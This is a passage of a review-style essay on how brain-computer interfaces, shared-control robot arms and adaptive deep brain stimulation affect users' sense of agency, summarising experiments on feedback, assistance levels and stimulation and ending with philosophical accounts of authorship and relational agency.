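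Flattering feedback may also change how well people perform. *Mine Works Better* describes experiments by Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup in which a BCI made people appear more successful than they were. This helped people who had been doing badly, but made those who had been doing well perform worse. If the device corrects a user's errors without her noticing, she may lose the information she needs to improve.

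### Does the missing feeling of movement matter?

Caspar and colleagues tested whether the lack of bodily feedback weakens the sense of agency. They had 27 volunteers press the key with their own finger and then with the robotic hand, and estimate the delay before the tone. The average estimates were the same for both hands, with a Bayes factor of 0.21 for a difference. They concluded that bodily feedback is not essential to the sense of agency.

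The averages conceal a difference between the hands, though. After the shortest delay, volunteers judged the gap to be 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one. After the longest, they judged it to be 624 with their own hand and 541 with the robotic one. The estimates for the robotic hand were closer to the middle of the range, as they would be if people were less sure and guessed. The volunteers always used the robotic hand second, when they were more tired. Because the experiment included no passive presses, it could not show whether either hand produced binding. The researchers also did not ask the volunteers to rate their control over their own finger, so they could not compare the hands on that measure.

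They have more direct evidence that poorer control goes with less agency. Volunteers whose imagined movements the decoder could classify better felt more in control of the robotic hand, although nobody had told them their scores. A second group of 30 practised on two consecutive days and showed the same relationship. These results are compatible with the finding by Evans and colleagues that decoder performance explained almost nothing. Nobody was tampering with the robotic hand, so with a better decoder it moved more often when the volunteer wanted it to, and decoding quality affected her sense of control through what she saw.

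However, the researchers did not vary control themselves, so they can't show that low control caused the weaker agency. Control was also poor overall. In the second group, the decoder was right 59% of the time on the first day and 62% on the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Binding in that group increased with felt control, but the correlation was only about 0.1, so knowing one tells you very little about the other.

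### One man's own hand

A more demanding test requires a body that moves without being controlled by the person's own nerves. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) worked with the same man as Noel and colleagues, who stimulated his forearm muscles to close his hand. A spinal cord injury had paralysed him, and he had used his implant for two years. He could not feel the position of his fingers, but he retained enough sensation to tell without looking which movement the stimulation had produced.

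In each trial, a voice told him to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. Once the decoder had recognized the attempt, the researchers could produce either that movement or its opposite. In one experiment, he saw only a virtual hand, placed over his hidden real one, while a meaningless pattern of stimulation moved nothing. He said that he had generated the movement in 94% of trials when the virtual hand made the cued movement and in 5% when it made the opposite one. In another, he felt his hand move while he saw a still image, and he said that he had generated the movement in 98% of trials when it matched the cue and in 9% when it was the opposite.

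A third experiment set sight and feeling against each other:

| What he saw | What his hand did | Trials in which he claimed the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Intended movement | Intended movement | 100% |
| Opposite movement | Intended movement | 69% |
| Intended movement | Opposite movement | 52% |
| Opposite movement | Opposite movement | 8% |

When what he felt conflicted with what he saw, what he felt counted slightly more. This qualifies the claim in the title of the 2015 study that vision dominates. Vision dominated there because it was the only useful feedback the participants had. The results also suggest that missing bodily feedback weakens the feeling of having made the movement much less than bodily feedback that conflicts with the intention. With a virtual hand and no informative sensation, he still claimed nearly all the correct movements as his own.

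The feedback also changed the brain signal. Before the hand moved, activity in his motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. Once it moved, the activity looked more like the movement his hand was actually making, even when that was the opposite of what he intended. The decoder therefore became better at recognizing his intention when the stimulation was right, and worse when it was wrong. A wrong movement of the virtual hand had no such effect. When a machine controls a person's own muscles, its mistakes can therefore corrupt the signal needed to detect them.

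The decoder also did better in trials where the participant said he had made the movement. Serino and colleagues think this suggests that the sense of agency improves control. In one of the two conflicting conditions, the decoder did better in these trials even though the feedback was the same in every trial. But clearer motor signals could equally have made him feel more in control.

### What the brain does beforehand

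In the two conflicting conditions, the feedback barely predicted whether he would claim the movement. Bertoni and colleagues reexamined these trials and found that his answer was related to the phase of a slow rhythm in the motor cortex, at about eight cycles per second. Phase is the point a wave has reached in its cycle. About a quarter of a second before his hand moved, the wave tended to be at one point in the trials where he later claimed the movement, and at roughly the opposite point in those where he later denied it. The strength of the rhythm and the average firing of the neurons did not differ between the two groups of trials.

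They found a similar pattern in his data from the earlier timing experiment. When he triggered the movement himself, this phase was associated with perceiving the movement as earlier than it was. When they triggered it while he rested, the phase made no difference.

This is the strongest evidence here that the sense of agency is not purely an inference from results, since the hand had not yet moved and he could not know whether it would move correctly. Bertoni and colleagues propose that motor areas send predictions to the areas that process touch and vision, and that the rhythm controls how well those predictions get through. In the 30 healthy volunteers, they found that the rhythm's phase before the movement was again related to agency ratings, and to how strongly motor areas communicated with the rest of the brain afterwards.

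However, the analysis of the healthy volunteers used only the faked trials, in which they had not caused the movement. The phase of their brain rhythms varied with how strongly they felt they had caused it. If the phase reflects a prediction, that prediction can make people feel they caused an event they had nothing to do with. The rhythm could also mark moments when the brain is readier to move, so that a movement then seems more natural. Nobody changed the rhythm to see whether the sense of agency changed with it, so the evidence is only a correlation.

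Signals recorded after the movement add less. From about 270 milliseconds after the decoder recognized the man's attempt, activity in his motor cortex differed between movements he claimed as his own and those he denied making. Most of this difference reflected whether the feedback had been right. Once Serino and colleagues removed the effect of the feedback, the remaining signal explained at most 3% of the variation in his sense of agency.

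### The same result by a different route

If users' feeling that they made a movement depended only on the match between intention and result, it would make no difference which part of the brain controlled the device. Nierula, Spanlang and colleagues (2019), in *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements*, tested this with 29 women who had never used a BCI. Each wore a headset that showed her a virtual body in place of her own. For a minute the virtual arm copied her real one, to make the body feel like hers. Then she kept still while the virtual arm pressed buttons in three conditions. In the first, she triggered it by imagining the arm movement. In the second, she looked at a flickering button, and the BCI detected the flicker in her visual cortex. In the third, she only watched.

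In all three conditions, the women saw the same arm press the button that an arrow had indicated. They felt the most agency when they imagined the movement, less when they used the flicker, and the least when they watched. At the end, 22 of the 29 said they had felt most in control when imagining the movement.

In each condition, the arm also knocked an object, such as a vase or a glass, off the table several times, and the object broke. The women felt more responsible for these accidents when they had imagined the movement than when they had controlled the arm by looking at a button or had just watched it. Looking at a button made them feel no more responsible than watching did. In both BCI conditions, they had wanted the arm to press the button and had not wanted to break anything.

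The way users control a machine with their brains therefore affects how much they feel they made the movement. One explanation is that imagining a movement engages the motor system, which predicts what the movement will look like. Across the conditions, women with more activity in motor areas did report more agency and responsibility. But within each condition, the link with agency disappeared, and the link with responsibility remained only when the women imagined the movement. The overall correlation may therefore exist mostly because imagining a movement both activates motor areas and feels more like acting.

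Another explanation needs no motor prediction. A woman who imagines her arm pressing a button and then sees it do so has had a thought that closely resembles the event, while a woman who stares at a flickering light has not, even if she wants the arm to move. On this reading, the sense of agency still depends on a match, but the event has to match what she was doing in her mind as well as the result she wanted. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the imagined movement provided both the motor activity and the resemblance.

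The idea that the sense of agency depends on how well the result matches the intention is therefore a good first approximation. It predicts the largest differences in every experiment that reversed the feedback, but it leaves out the person's belief that the device is working, how they control the device, and perhaps the state of their brain just before the movement.

### From novices to people who live with an implant

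Most of these volunteers had working arms, wore EEG caps and had practised for a few hours at most. The woman with the implant attempts movements instead of only imagining them, her signal is clearer than theirs, and she may use the device for years.

The effect of a match seems to carry over. When a virtual hand was his only feedback, the man with the implant distinguished right from wrong movements more sharply (94% against 5%) than the novices did with their cursor (84% against 20–34%). His decoder identified all four movements with more than 90% accuracy, so a wrong movement probably stood out as one he had not made.

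The novices' tolerance of delays and faked control is less likely to carry over. They accepted movements that arrived seconds late because they had never experienced anything better. Someone who uses a fast decoder every day might well notice a lag of half a second. But experience can also make people more tolerant of delay. The man's hand typically moved more than a second after the signal to start, and Bertoni and colleagues think he still felt strong agency because he was used to the delay. Neither implant study tested whether he would say he had made a movement that the researchers triggered at random while he was trying to make it.

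The timing experiment, the feedback experiments and the analysis of brain rhythms all involved the same man with an implant, so they are not independent of each other and give little basis for conclusions about anyone else. Repeating the trials hundreds of times makes the results reliable for him, but doesn't show how far they depend on his unusual skill, his remaining sensation or the changes in his brain since his injury. Electrical stimulation also feels different from a natural movement, and he may have learned to recognize its patterns on his skin. A person who has no sensation in her arm, or who controls a robot arm, could not rely on those cues.

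Interviews can reveal doubts that a yes-or-no question can miss. *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025) reports interviews with seven people who had tried to control a computer with a consumer EEG headset. All seven felt only partial or low control. Some gave the machine part of the credit, and one wondered whether "sometimes the computer didn't do it". Their BCI was reading their brain activity, yet they sound less confident than most of the volunteers whose EEG caps Bashford and Mehring had left unconnected. The two studies used different questions and tasks, and seven people, two of them motivated by friendship with a researcher, can't represent BCI users in general. They also had little time to learn how their decoder tended to fail. A long-term user might learn this well enough to recognize when the software had corrected a movement that her own signal would have gotten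 wrong.

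## Does more help from the machine make users feel less in control?

Assistance changes what the user sees, usually in the direction she wants, whereas experimenters who reverse a cursor or fake a hand's movements change it without helping her. Researchers have found that more help can make users feel either more or less in control. Help should increase the feeling if it depends on the result matching the user's intention, and reduce it if it depends on the machine doing exactly what she told it to do.

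### Five levels of help

Collier and colleagues recruited 24 people through a research centre at their university, more than half of them aged 18 to 24. They steered a robot arm to a small can with a joystick while software blended its own command with theirs. The researchers had given the software the can's position, so its command always pointed straight at the can and nobody received wrong help.

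Each person reached for the can ten times, in five pairs, without knowing the assistance level (α). After each pair, they said which reach had involved more help. They then rated the second reach on four statements: the arm moved as they wanted, they felt in control of its movement, it did not move as they intended, and they felt they were causing the movement. Over the five pairs, each person rated α levels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 once.

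Agency ratings fell on all four statements as α rose. Almost all of the drop came between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. Ratings did not differ reliably between 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1. A little help therefore caused no loss of agency detectable with 24 participants, perhaps because they barely noticed it. When two reaches differed in α by only 0.1, most participants said the help was equal.

The researchers varied α themselves, in random order, so α very probably caused the drop. But the procedure may have exaggerated the drop, because participants had just compared how much help they got in two reaches and so had the help in mind when they answered questions about their control.

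Reaches that people rated higher for agency also tended to follow longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues suggest that users may have to trade agency against performance. The correlation is poor evidence for this because α, the machine's share of control, affects both. At α = 1 the arm goes straight to the can whichever way the user pushes, so the path is short and the user has little sense of steering. Lowering α makes paths longer and gives the user more control. Agency ratings and path length would therefore rise together even if feeling in control had no effect on how well people steered. Testing for such an effect would require comparing reaches made at the same α, which the researchers do not report. The 120 data points are also not independent, because they come from 24 people who contributed five each.

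### A measure the robot could compute

Users can't fill in a questionnaire while they are reaching, so Collier and colleagues looked for a quantity that the robot could calculate as it moved. They propose the disagreement angle, the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm moves. Suppose the user pushes the joystick 30° to one side of the can. With the blending formula, the disagreement angle is about 7° at α = 0.25, 15° at 0.5, 23° at 0.75 and 30° at 1. If she points straight at the can, the angle is zero at every level, and the software could be doing all the steering without her seeing any sign of it.

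Larger angles went with agency ratings below the neutral point. The researchers connect this to the comparator model, because people expect the arm to go where they push it. But the angle also grows with α, so these data cannot show whether people were responding to the angle or to something else about the help.

The measure would also be misleading for a brain-computer interface. A joystick user can feel which way she pushed, but the woman with the implant knows only what she attempted. If the software halves a 20° error in her decoded command, the arm moves closer to what she meant. But the disagreement angle is 10°, which a robot monitoring her agency would treat as a loss. The relevant angle for her is between the movement and her intention, which the robot can't measure directly.

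### What people did with a dial

In the second part of the experiment, participants set α themselves with a dial, which they could turn before or during each attempt. They made eight attempts in all, each time grasping a thin water bottle or lifting a golf ball off a tee. The researchers told them that speed didn't matter.

α stayed constant in 66.7% of the 192 attempts, and participants changed it noticeably in 15.6%. It averaged close to 0.5 in 53.6% of attempts, close to 1 in 20.3%, and 0 in 4.7%.

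This does not show that people want to share control equally. The dial started at 0.5 every time, and people often leave a default alone, especially when their attention is on a joystick and a golf ball. Some did choose, however. Since α was constant in 66.7% of attempts but averaged about 0.5 in only 53.6%, in at least 13% of attempts the participant must have picked another setting beforehand and kept to it. Maximum help was also about four times as common as no help. People who had reported feeling less in control at high α sometimes chose it anyway, so a loss of agency does not by itself mean that they would refuse the help. (Even at α = 1, they still decided when this arm moved.)

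Collier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gopinath, Jain and Argall in which users adjusted the assistance to their own taste. The users settled on versions that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

It may also matter who decides what the machine will do. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked people to rate their sense of agency as users of household robots at four levels of autonomy. Ratings were lower when a robot acted on its own and when a third party programmed or operated it, but they stayed high when the user had programmed the robot, even though it also acted on its own. This suggests that someone can give up control of each movement and still feel in charge if she set the rules. Collier and colleagues' four statements could not detect this because they are all about the arm's movement.

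### People who need the arm

Young adults with working arms lose little when they let a robot handle a golf ball for them. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues studied ten people with spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not pick up any of the test objects unaided. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two ways of controlling a robot arm. In manual mode, the user moved and turned the gripper step by step. In autonomous mode, the user clicked on an object in a camera image and the robot fetched it. Participants fetched six objects from two shelves in weekly sessions of one to two hours for three weeks.

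The autonomous group needed fewer commands, but the manual group was slightly more satisfied. On a questionnaire about how a device affects a person's life, scored from −3 to +3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00. In interviews, participants saw the benefit of the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge.

This study found that saving people a lot of effort did not make them more satisfied. It does not establish that disabled users prefer control to convenience, though roboticists cite it as evidence of that. The gap of 0.19 is small beside the spread within the autonomous group (a standard deviation of 0.67), and the researchers report no test of it. The autonomous group also scored higher on the self-esteem part of the questionnaire. Each person used only one mode, so nobody compared the two, and the questionnaire did not ask whether users felt that they had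 made the movements. A later and fuller report, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), adds that the manual group learned quickly and that by the end the two groups took about equally long.

In the autonomous group, people who had to click more often were much less satisfied (r = −0.90), while in the manual group the relationship was weak (r = −0.30). Both correlations come from a handful of people. Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate their own poor performance better than the machine's.

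Research on robots that feed people gives some support for this. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) studied the preferences of people with mobility impairments, who, according to Collier and colleagues, tended to prefer modes that took more effort and left them more control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that ratings varied with the severity of people's impairments, and suggest that those with milder limitations expected more of the robot. If so, able-bodied volunteers may be a poor guide to how someone with severe paralysis would rate the same help.

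### Three levels of autonomy with brain signals

In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), researchers at the Japanese company Araya compared three levels of autonomy for robots that people controlled partly through EEG. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, where each pair had to serve themselves the right food and drink. At the lowest level, users steered the robot by looking at parts of the screen, chose objects by looking at them, and picked an action by imagining a movement. At the middle level, users looked at a place and the robot drove there itself. At the highest level, users chose a meal and a drink using only imagined movements, and the robot did the rest.

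| | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time for the task | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

Participants generally preferred the highest level of assistance, which they found easier to use and less tiring, although some wanted to be able to intervene. Its success rate was lower, probably because the EEG decoder made every choice at that level and was right only 59% of the time. At the middle level, eye tracking identified the object before the decoder chose an action.

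The evidence on agency is weak. The three levels differed significantly, but only barely, on one half of the agency questionnaire (p = 0.046). They did not differ significantly on the other half, which covers feelings of helplessness. No two levels differed significantly from each other. The closest were the middle and highest levels, where the middle level scored better (p = 0.065). This is only a trend, and the levels differed in their input devices as well as their autonomy, but the researchers take it as a sign that the middle level preserves agency.

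If agency depended only on how many decisions the user makes, people should have felt most in control at the lowest level of assistance. Their scores there were not reliably higher than at the other levels, probably because they had to do everything with an unreliable signal and 13 of the 15 pairs failed.

### Help that people credit to themselves

A series of experiments in Japan found that help can strengthen the sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square, and rated how much control they had over it. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. The researchers had told participants only that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control.

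At the two longer delays, students felt more in control and reached the square sooner when the computer discarded some of their commands. At the shortest delay, this help improved neither their speed nor how much control they felt. Wen and colleagues argue that when people act continuously and the feedback is late, they can't match each command with its effect, so when the dot reaches the square, they infer that they were steering it.

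Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during*, continuous action, varied the amount of help. Sixty people, in two experiments of 30, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that slid unpredictably from side to side. Software shrank their errors by a set percentage. If the joystick alone would have put the cursor 30 millimetres from the centre, 33% help put it 20 millimetres away and 90% help put it 3 millimetres away. This is the formula that Collier and colleagues used, applied to a position instead of a direction, yet the ratings came out very differently:

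| Share set by the software | Agency with the robot arm, compared with no help (Collier and colleagues) | Control rating with the cursor, compared with no help (Ueda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or 33% | No reliable change | Higher |
| 50% or 66% | Lower | No reliable change |
| 75% to 90% | Lower still | No reliable change |
| 95% | Not tested | Lower |
| 100% | Lower, much as at 75% | Lower |

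In the cursor task, people could hand over nine tenths of the work without feeling that they had lost control. Ueda and colleagues did not tell them about the help, so they were not knowingly taking credit for it. But Ueda and colleagues report that Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) did tell participants about the assistance and found the same rise in agency as Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues describe a similar result from Metcalfe and Greene, in which people's ratings of their own agency followed their performance even when they knew that outside factors had caused most of the improvement.

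### Can both sets of results be right?

One possible explanation that reconciles these findings is that people feel a movement is their own when it serves their goal and they don't easily notice that it differs from their command. When the difference is obvious, they may not feel the movement is theirs, even if the help is good.

The two experiments in the table fit this. People tracking the bar never saw where the joystick alone would have put the cursor, so a correction looked like good tracking. The robot arm moved at no more than ten centimetres a second towards a stationary can, and anyone who pushed the joystick forward and saw the arm veer right could tell that something else was steering. When Ueda and colleagues reanalysed their data, they found that control ratings were lower when the cursor was further from the position the joystick would have given. This gap, like the disagreement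 angle, measures the mismatch between the user's input and the resulting movement. Despite their different results, both studies are consistent with this mismatch reducing the feeling of control, although in both it rose with the amount of help.

*Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* tested the claim about goals more directly. A machine pushed on people as they moved towards a target. Their sense of agency was maintained when the push led to the right target but fell when it led to a wrong one, even though they were then contributing more of the movement themselves. Collier and colleagues never gave wrong help, so they measured how much agency people lose with an assistant that always has the right goal. An assistant that has to infer the goal will sometimes be wrong, and should reduce agency more.

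Good help that people can feel has also been tested, with poor results. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, studied 20 able-bodied people who worked a virtual gripper by moving one shoulder in a harness, as users of some artificial hands do. When the floor beneath the gripped object vanished, participants had to squeeze to stop it from falling. In seven of the eight conditions, software also tightened the gripper, starting 0 to 600 milliseconds after the object began to slip. Participants knew about the help and could feel it through a cable.

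Help lowered agency at every delay, even though participants believed it improved their performance. The loss was smallest when help came after 400 or 500 milliseconds, close to the typical reaction time of 380 milliseconds, and participants called this help "natural" and "synchronous". Davis and colleagues conclude that help should arrive when the user would have acted anyway. But immediate help shortened the fall by 25 centimetres on average, while help after 500 milliseconds shortened it by only 2.5, so agency may have recovered only because users were again doing most of the task themselves. If timing matters apart from the amount of help, agency should drop again when help comes later than the user's own reaction, but the evidence for that drop is weak (p = 0.061).

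Davis and colleagues suggest that better performance did not raise agency in their experiment because participants had a direct, physical connection to the gripper and so did not need to infer their control from the result. The students with the delayed dot had to make that inference. This fits the cue integration account, which holds that people rely on whichever evidence is more trustworthy.

The effect of knowing about the help is less clear. Participants in the experiments by Collier and Davis knew about it and felt less agency, while those of Inoue and colleagues knew about it and felt more. Perhaps agency depends on whether users can tell which parts of a movement came from the machine, which they can't do just by knowing that the machine is helping. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments independently varied whether the help served the goal, how visibly it departed from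 the command and whether the user knew about it. Until someone does so in one task, other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

Help that users don't notice can also cause problems. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people remotely controlled a pair of robot arms with help that adapted to their emotional state. They reported a strong sense of control but were slightly less satisfied than people whose help followed fixed rules. The researchers attribute this to the unpredictability of help that keeps changing. They also suggest that operators who don't realize control has shifted can work against the assistant. Any system that raises α as its confidence rises shifts control in this way.

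These findings suggest that as brain-computer interface decoders improve, the same level of help will reduce users' sense of agency more, while they need it less. None of these researchers tested this prediction with implanted users. Someone with a noisy EEG decoder is much like the students with the delayed dot. She can't tell what her command should have produced, so she will probably judge by the result, as Evans and colleagues' volunteers did, and claim a smooth correction as her own. Someone with a fast, accurate implant is more like the joystick user, who notices when the arm goes elsewhere. *Sense of Agency in Brain-Computer Interface-Controlled Lower-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* makes the related argument that robots that help patients walk must leave them able to perceive their own contribution, but it reports no data.

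A designer can also raise the sense of agency without changing how much control the user has. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to stop a moving circle near a goal by pressing a key, and told them that in 86% of trials the circle would stop by itself whatever they did. In half of those automatic trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key. People felt more agency over the stop when they saw the flash, although neither the flash nor the key press affected it. A robot arm that lit up whenever the decoder registered an attempt to reach might likewise make the woman feel more in control of the cup, even if the software steered exactly as before.

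## What changes when the device acts on the brain itself?

When a robot arm goes to the wrong cup, its user still wants the right one and can see the mistake. A deep brain stimulator can change what its user wants. Its pulses alter activity in brain areas involved in movement, mood and motivation, so they may affect the decision to reach as well as the reach itself. In Parkinson's disease, a change in what a patient wants is an occasional side effect. In psychiatry, where doctors want to lift a mood or weaken an urge, it can be the purpose of the treatment.

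### From constant to closed-loop stimulation

A conventional stimulator delivers the same pulses day and night. A clinician sets their strength by trial and error, and the patient can usually only switch the device on and off or adjust it within narrow limits. But the symptoms of Parkinson's disease come and go as medication takes effect and wears off, so a setting strong enough for the worst symptoms may be too strong at other times and, for example, slur the patient's speech.

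In a closed-loop system, the implanted electrodes also record the combined activity of the neurons around them. Most systems for Parkinson's disease track the beta rhythm, at 13 to 30 cycles per second, which tends to be stronger when medication has worn off and movement is slow. A controller compares the strength of this rhythm with thresholds a clinician chose and adjusts the stimulation.

*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of controller. A single-threshold controller increases stimulation whenever beta activity crosses the threshold, and can react to bursts that last about half a second. A dual-threshold controller increases stimulation when beta activity is above an upper threshold, reduces it when beta activity is below a lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It updates every few minutes,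 so it follows the slow effects of medication and ignores single bursts.

A clinician might let a dual-threshold controller vary the current between 2.0 and 2.6 milliamps. As the morning dose wears off, beta climbs above the upper threshold and the current rises towards 2.6. When the next dose takes effect, beta falls and the current drops back towards 2.0. Eight patients who used a commercial system at home had an average range of 0.6 milliamps.

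Shared-control software for a robot arm estimates what the user is trying to do, while this controller estimates only how bad the patient's symptoms are. Beta is an imperfect guide to severity, explaining about 17% to 20% of the variation between patients, though the controller relies on changes within one patient, which that figure does not measure. Beta does not track tremor, and some patients have too little of it to use. Heartbeats and body movements can also contaminate the recording and trigger or suppress stimulation at the wrong time.

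### What the trials found

Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease has been in clinical use since January 2025, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026). The main evidence comes from the ADAPT-PD trial, reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). The trial enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. Those who tolerated both controllers used each for 30 days without knowing which one was on. They kept diaries of how long each day their symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements.

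The trial met its goal, with 91% of participants reaching the target on the dual threshold and 79% on the single threshold. But the target was lenient. Participants could lose up to two hours of good time a day compared with constant stimulation and still count as successes, and the researchers set that limit after the fact.

With adaptive stimulation, good time rose by about 1.4 hours a day on average, mostly with the dual threshold, but the change varied widely between people. With the dual threshold, 22 people had more good time than on constant stimulation and 13 had less. With the single threshold, 13 had more and 16 had less. Participants knew when they had switched to adaptive stimulation, so their expectations may have affected their diaries. Koeglsperger and colleagues conclude that nobody has clearly shown adaptive stimulation to be better.

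About 45% of participants preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries recorded less good time with it. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that it may have felt steadier, caused fewer side effects at certain times of day, or given people a greater sense of control. Hope for a new treatment could also explain this preference, since participants knew when they switched from constant stimulation.

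Results from smaller studies are just as mixed. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, the eight patients with the commercial system reported better overall well-being on adaptive than on constant stimulation, and six stayed on adaptive, but they too knew which treatment they were getting. In *Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment*, a double-blind comparison in seven people whose feet sometimes froze as they walked, adaptive and constant stimulation helped about equally.

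The results are stronger for epilepsy, where the stimulator responds to the onset of a seizure. Fleeting and colleagues report a study of 324 patients whose seizures had fallen by a median of 82% after three years. This use raises few questions about authorship, because stopping a seizure doesn't override anything the patient was trying to do.

### Psychiatry is much further behind

Even constant stimulation has had mixed results in treating depression. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that 10 of 25 patients improved significantly in one trial, but researchers stopped two larger ones early because interim results showed no significant difference between real stimulation and the control. Fleeting and colleagues report that choosing the target from maps of each patient's nerve fibres has raised long-term response rates from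 about 50% to about 80%. The multicentre TRANSCEND trial is testing that method.

*Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes the best-known closed-loop result, which comes from one person with severe depression. Researchers found that fast activity in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, tracked how bad her symptoms were. They implanted a device that stimulated a different region whenever it detected this activity, and her depression went into a rapid and lasting remission. A 2025 review, *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, found only five closed-loop studies in psychiatry, each with one to five participants. The studies covered depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress and binge eating.

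A single remission cannot show whether the closed loop helped, because constant stimulation at the same site might have worked too. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial that should give better evidence. The researchers first place temporary electrodes in each patient to find a signal that tracks the depression and a site where stimulation relieves it. They then implant a permanent device and compare closed-loop stimulation with stimulation on a fixed schedule, without telling patients which they are getting.

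The choice of signal affects authorship as well as treatment. When the arm drifts left, a BCI's software can't always distinguish a decoder error from a deliberate swerve. A mood signal may be ambiguous in the same way. If a patient is grieving for her sister, her brain activity could resemble the start of a relapse, and the device would then stimulate her brain to relieve a grief she has good reason to feel. Nobody has tested how often this would happen, and there are too few patients to do so.

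### When the intention changes

Fleeting and colleagues describe an experiment by Valerie Voon's laboratory that comes close to steering a decision. Nine people with Parkinson's disease played a card game in which they could bet or hold back. The researchers had found that theta, a slow rhythm, in the stimulated brain area predicted how much risk people took. They set the device to stimulate for one second whenever theta rose about two standard deviations above its resting level. Players avoided risk more with this stimulation than without it.

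Suppose one of these players decides not to bet just after the device has fired, and doesn't bet. Her action matches her intention. In the experiments on cursors, virtual hands and robot arms, people disowned movements mainly when what happened differed from what they intended. A device that changes the intention itself creates no such difference, so she can't detect its influence through her sense of agency. The experiment did not test this, because it measured only bets, but both the comparator model and the inference theory predict that she would feel the choice was hers.

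In *Agency and intervention*, Roskies (2015) argues against concluding that an action was not a person's own just because a machine interfered. She starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist can read a man's brain and will step in only if the man is about to make a choice that the neuroscientist dislikes. If the neuroscientist steps in, most people think the man is not responsible for what he does. If the man happens to choose what the neuroscientist wanted, the neuroscientist does nothing, and most people think the man is responsible, even though he could not have done otherwise.

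Roskies then changes the story so that Harry has brain damage that stops his decisions from reaching his muscles. A helpful neuroscientist detects each decision on one side of the damage and sends a pulse to the other side, so that Harry does what he decided to do. The neuroscientist intervenes every time Harry moves, yet he gives Harry agency instead of taking it away. Roskies concludes that what matters is how an intervention affects the person's capacities.

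She proposes eight questions for judging this. Does the person form an intention? Do they form it in the normal way, rather than the device simply causing it? Do they act for reasons? Did they form the beliefs behind those reasons rationally? Do they endorse the desires that move them? Can they still assess their intention rationally? Can they hold back? Does the action feel voluntary to them? The more often the answer is no, or only partly yes, the more the person's agency has diminished.

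Stimulation that eases a tremor does well on this test, and so does the robot arm, which works much like the helpful neuroscientist. The card player is harder to judge. She has reasons for refusing the bet and can probably reconsider, but it is unclear whether she formed the intention in the normal way. If her illness or her treatment had made her gamble compulsively, the pulse may have given her back the ability to weigh risks. If she already played sensibly, it may have made her timid. The same pulse can restore agency in one person and reduce it in another, which supports Roskies's focus on capacities.

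Her test has a weakness, though, because stimulation could change some of the answers. A Dutch patient known as Mr B. had constant stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. His doctors reported in 2014 that he had become devoted to Johnny Cash's music, bought his records, and felt more confident when listening to them. When the stimulation stopped, he lost interest. He wholeheartedly endorsed his new taste while the stimulation was on, so he would have passed the question about endorsement.

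Among philosophers of autonomy, internalists hold that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection, while externalists also require that it came about in the right way. An internalist has little reason to object to Mr B.'s taste in music, but an externalist may object even if Mr B. is delighted with it. His case is harmless, but the same disagreement applies to a stimulator that makes someone content with a bad marriage.

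### The people around the patient

If stimulation can change what a person wants without her noticing, other people may notice the change before she does. In *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency*, Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a patient who becomes impulsive after surgery. Her family is bewildered, but she does not see that anything has changed.

Sara Goering, Eran Klein, Darin Dougherty and Alik Widge gave other people a central role in their 2017 account of closed-loop stimulation. They worried that automatic adjustment could leave the patient out of decisions about her treatment. With a conventional stimulator, a patient who feels wrong goes back to the clinic, describes how she feels, and discusses what to change. An algorithm that adjusts her mood by itself removes many of these conversations. This matters more in psychiatry than in Parkinson's disease, because people expect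 some conscious say over their moods and choices but not over a tremor.

Their answer draws on relational accounts of agency, on which nobody acts entirely alone. People work out what they want by talking to others, and rely on friends, family and carers to help them act on it. Such help can strengthen agency, as when a good friend reminds someone of what she cares about, or weaken it, as when a domineering friend tells her what to want. Goering and colleagues extended this idea to implants, asking whether a device supports its user as a good friend would. Goering, Brown and Klein later drew on disability theory in *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency* to argue that neural devices give a kind of assistance with agency itself.

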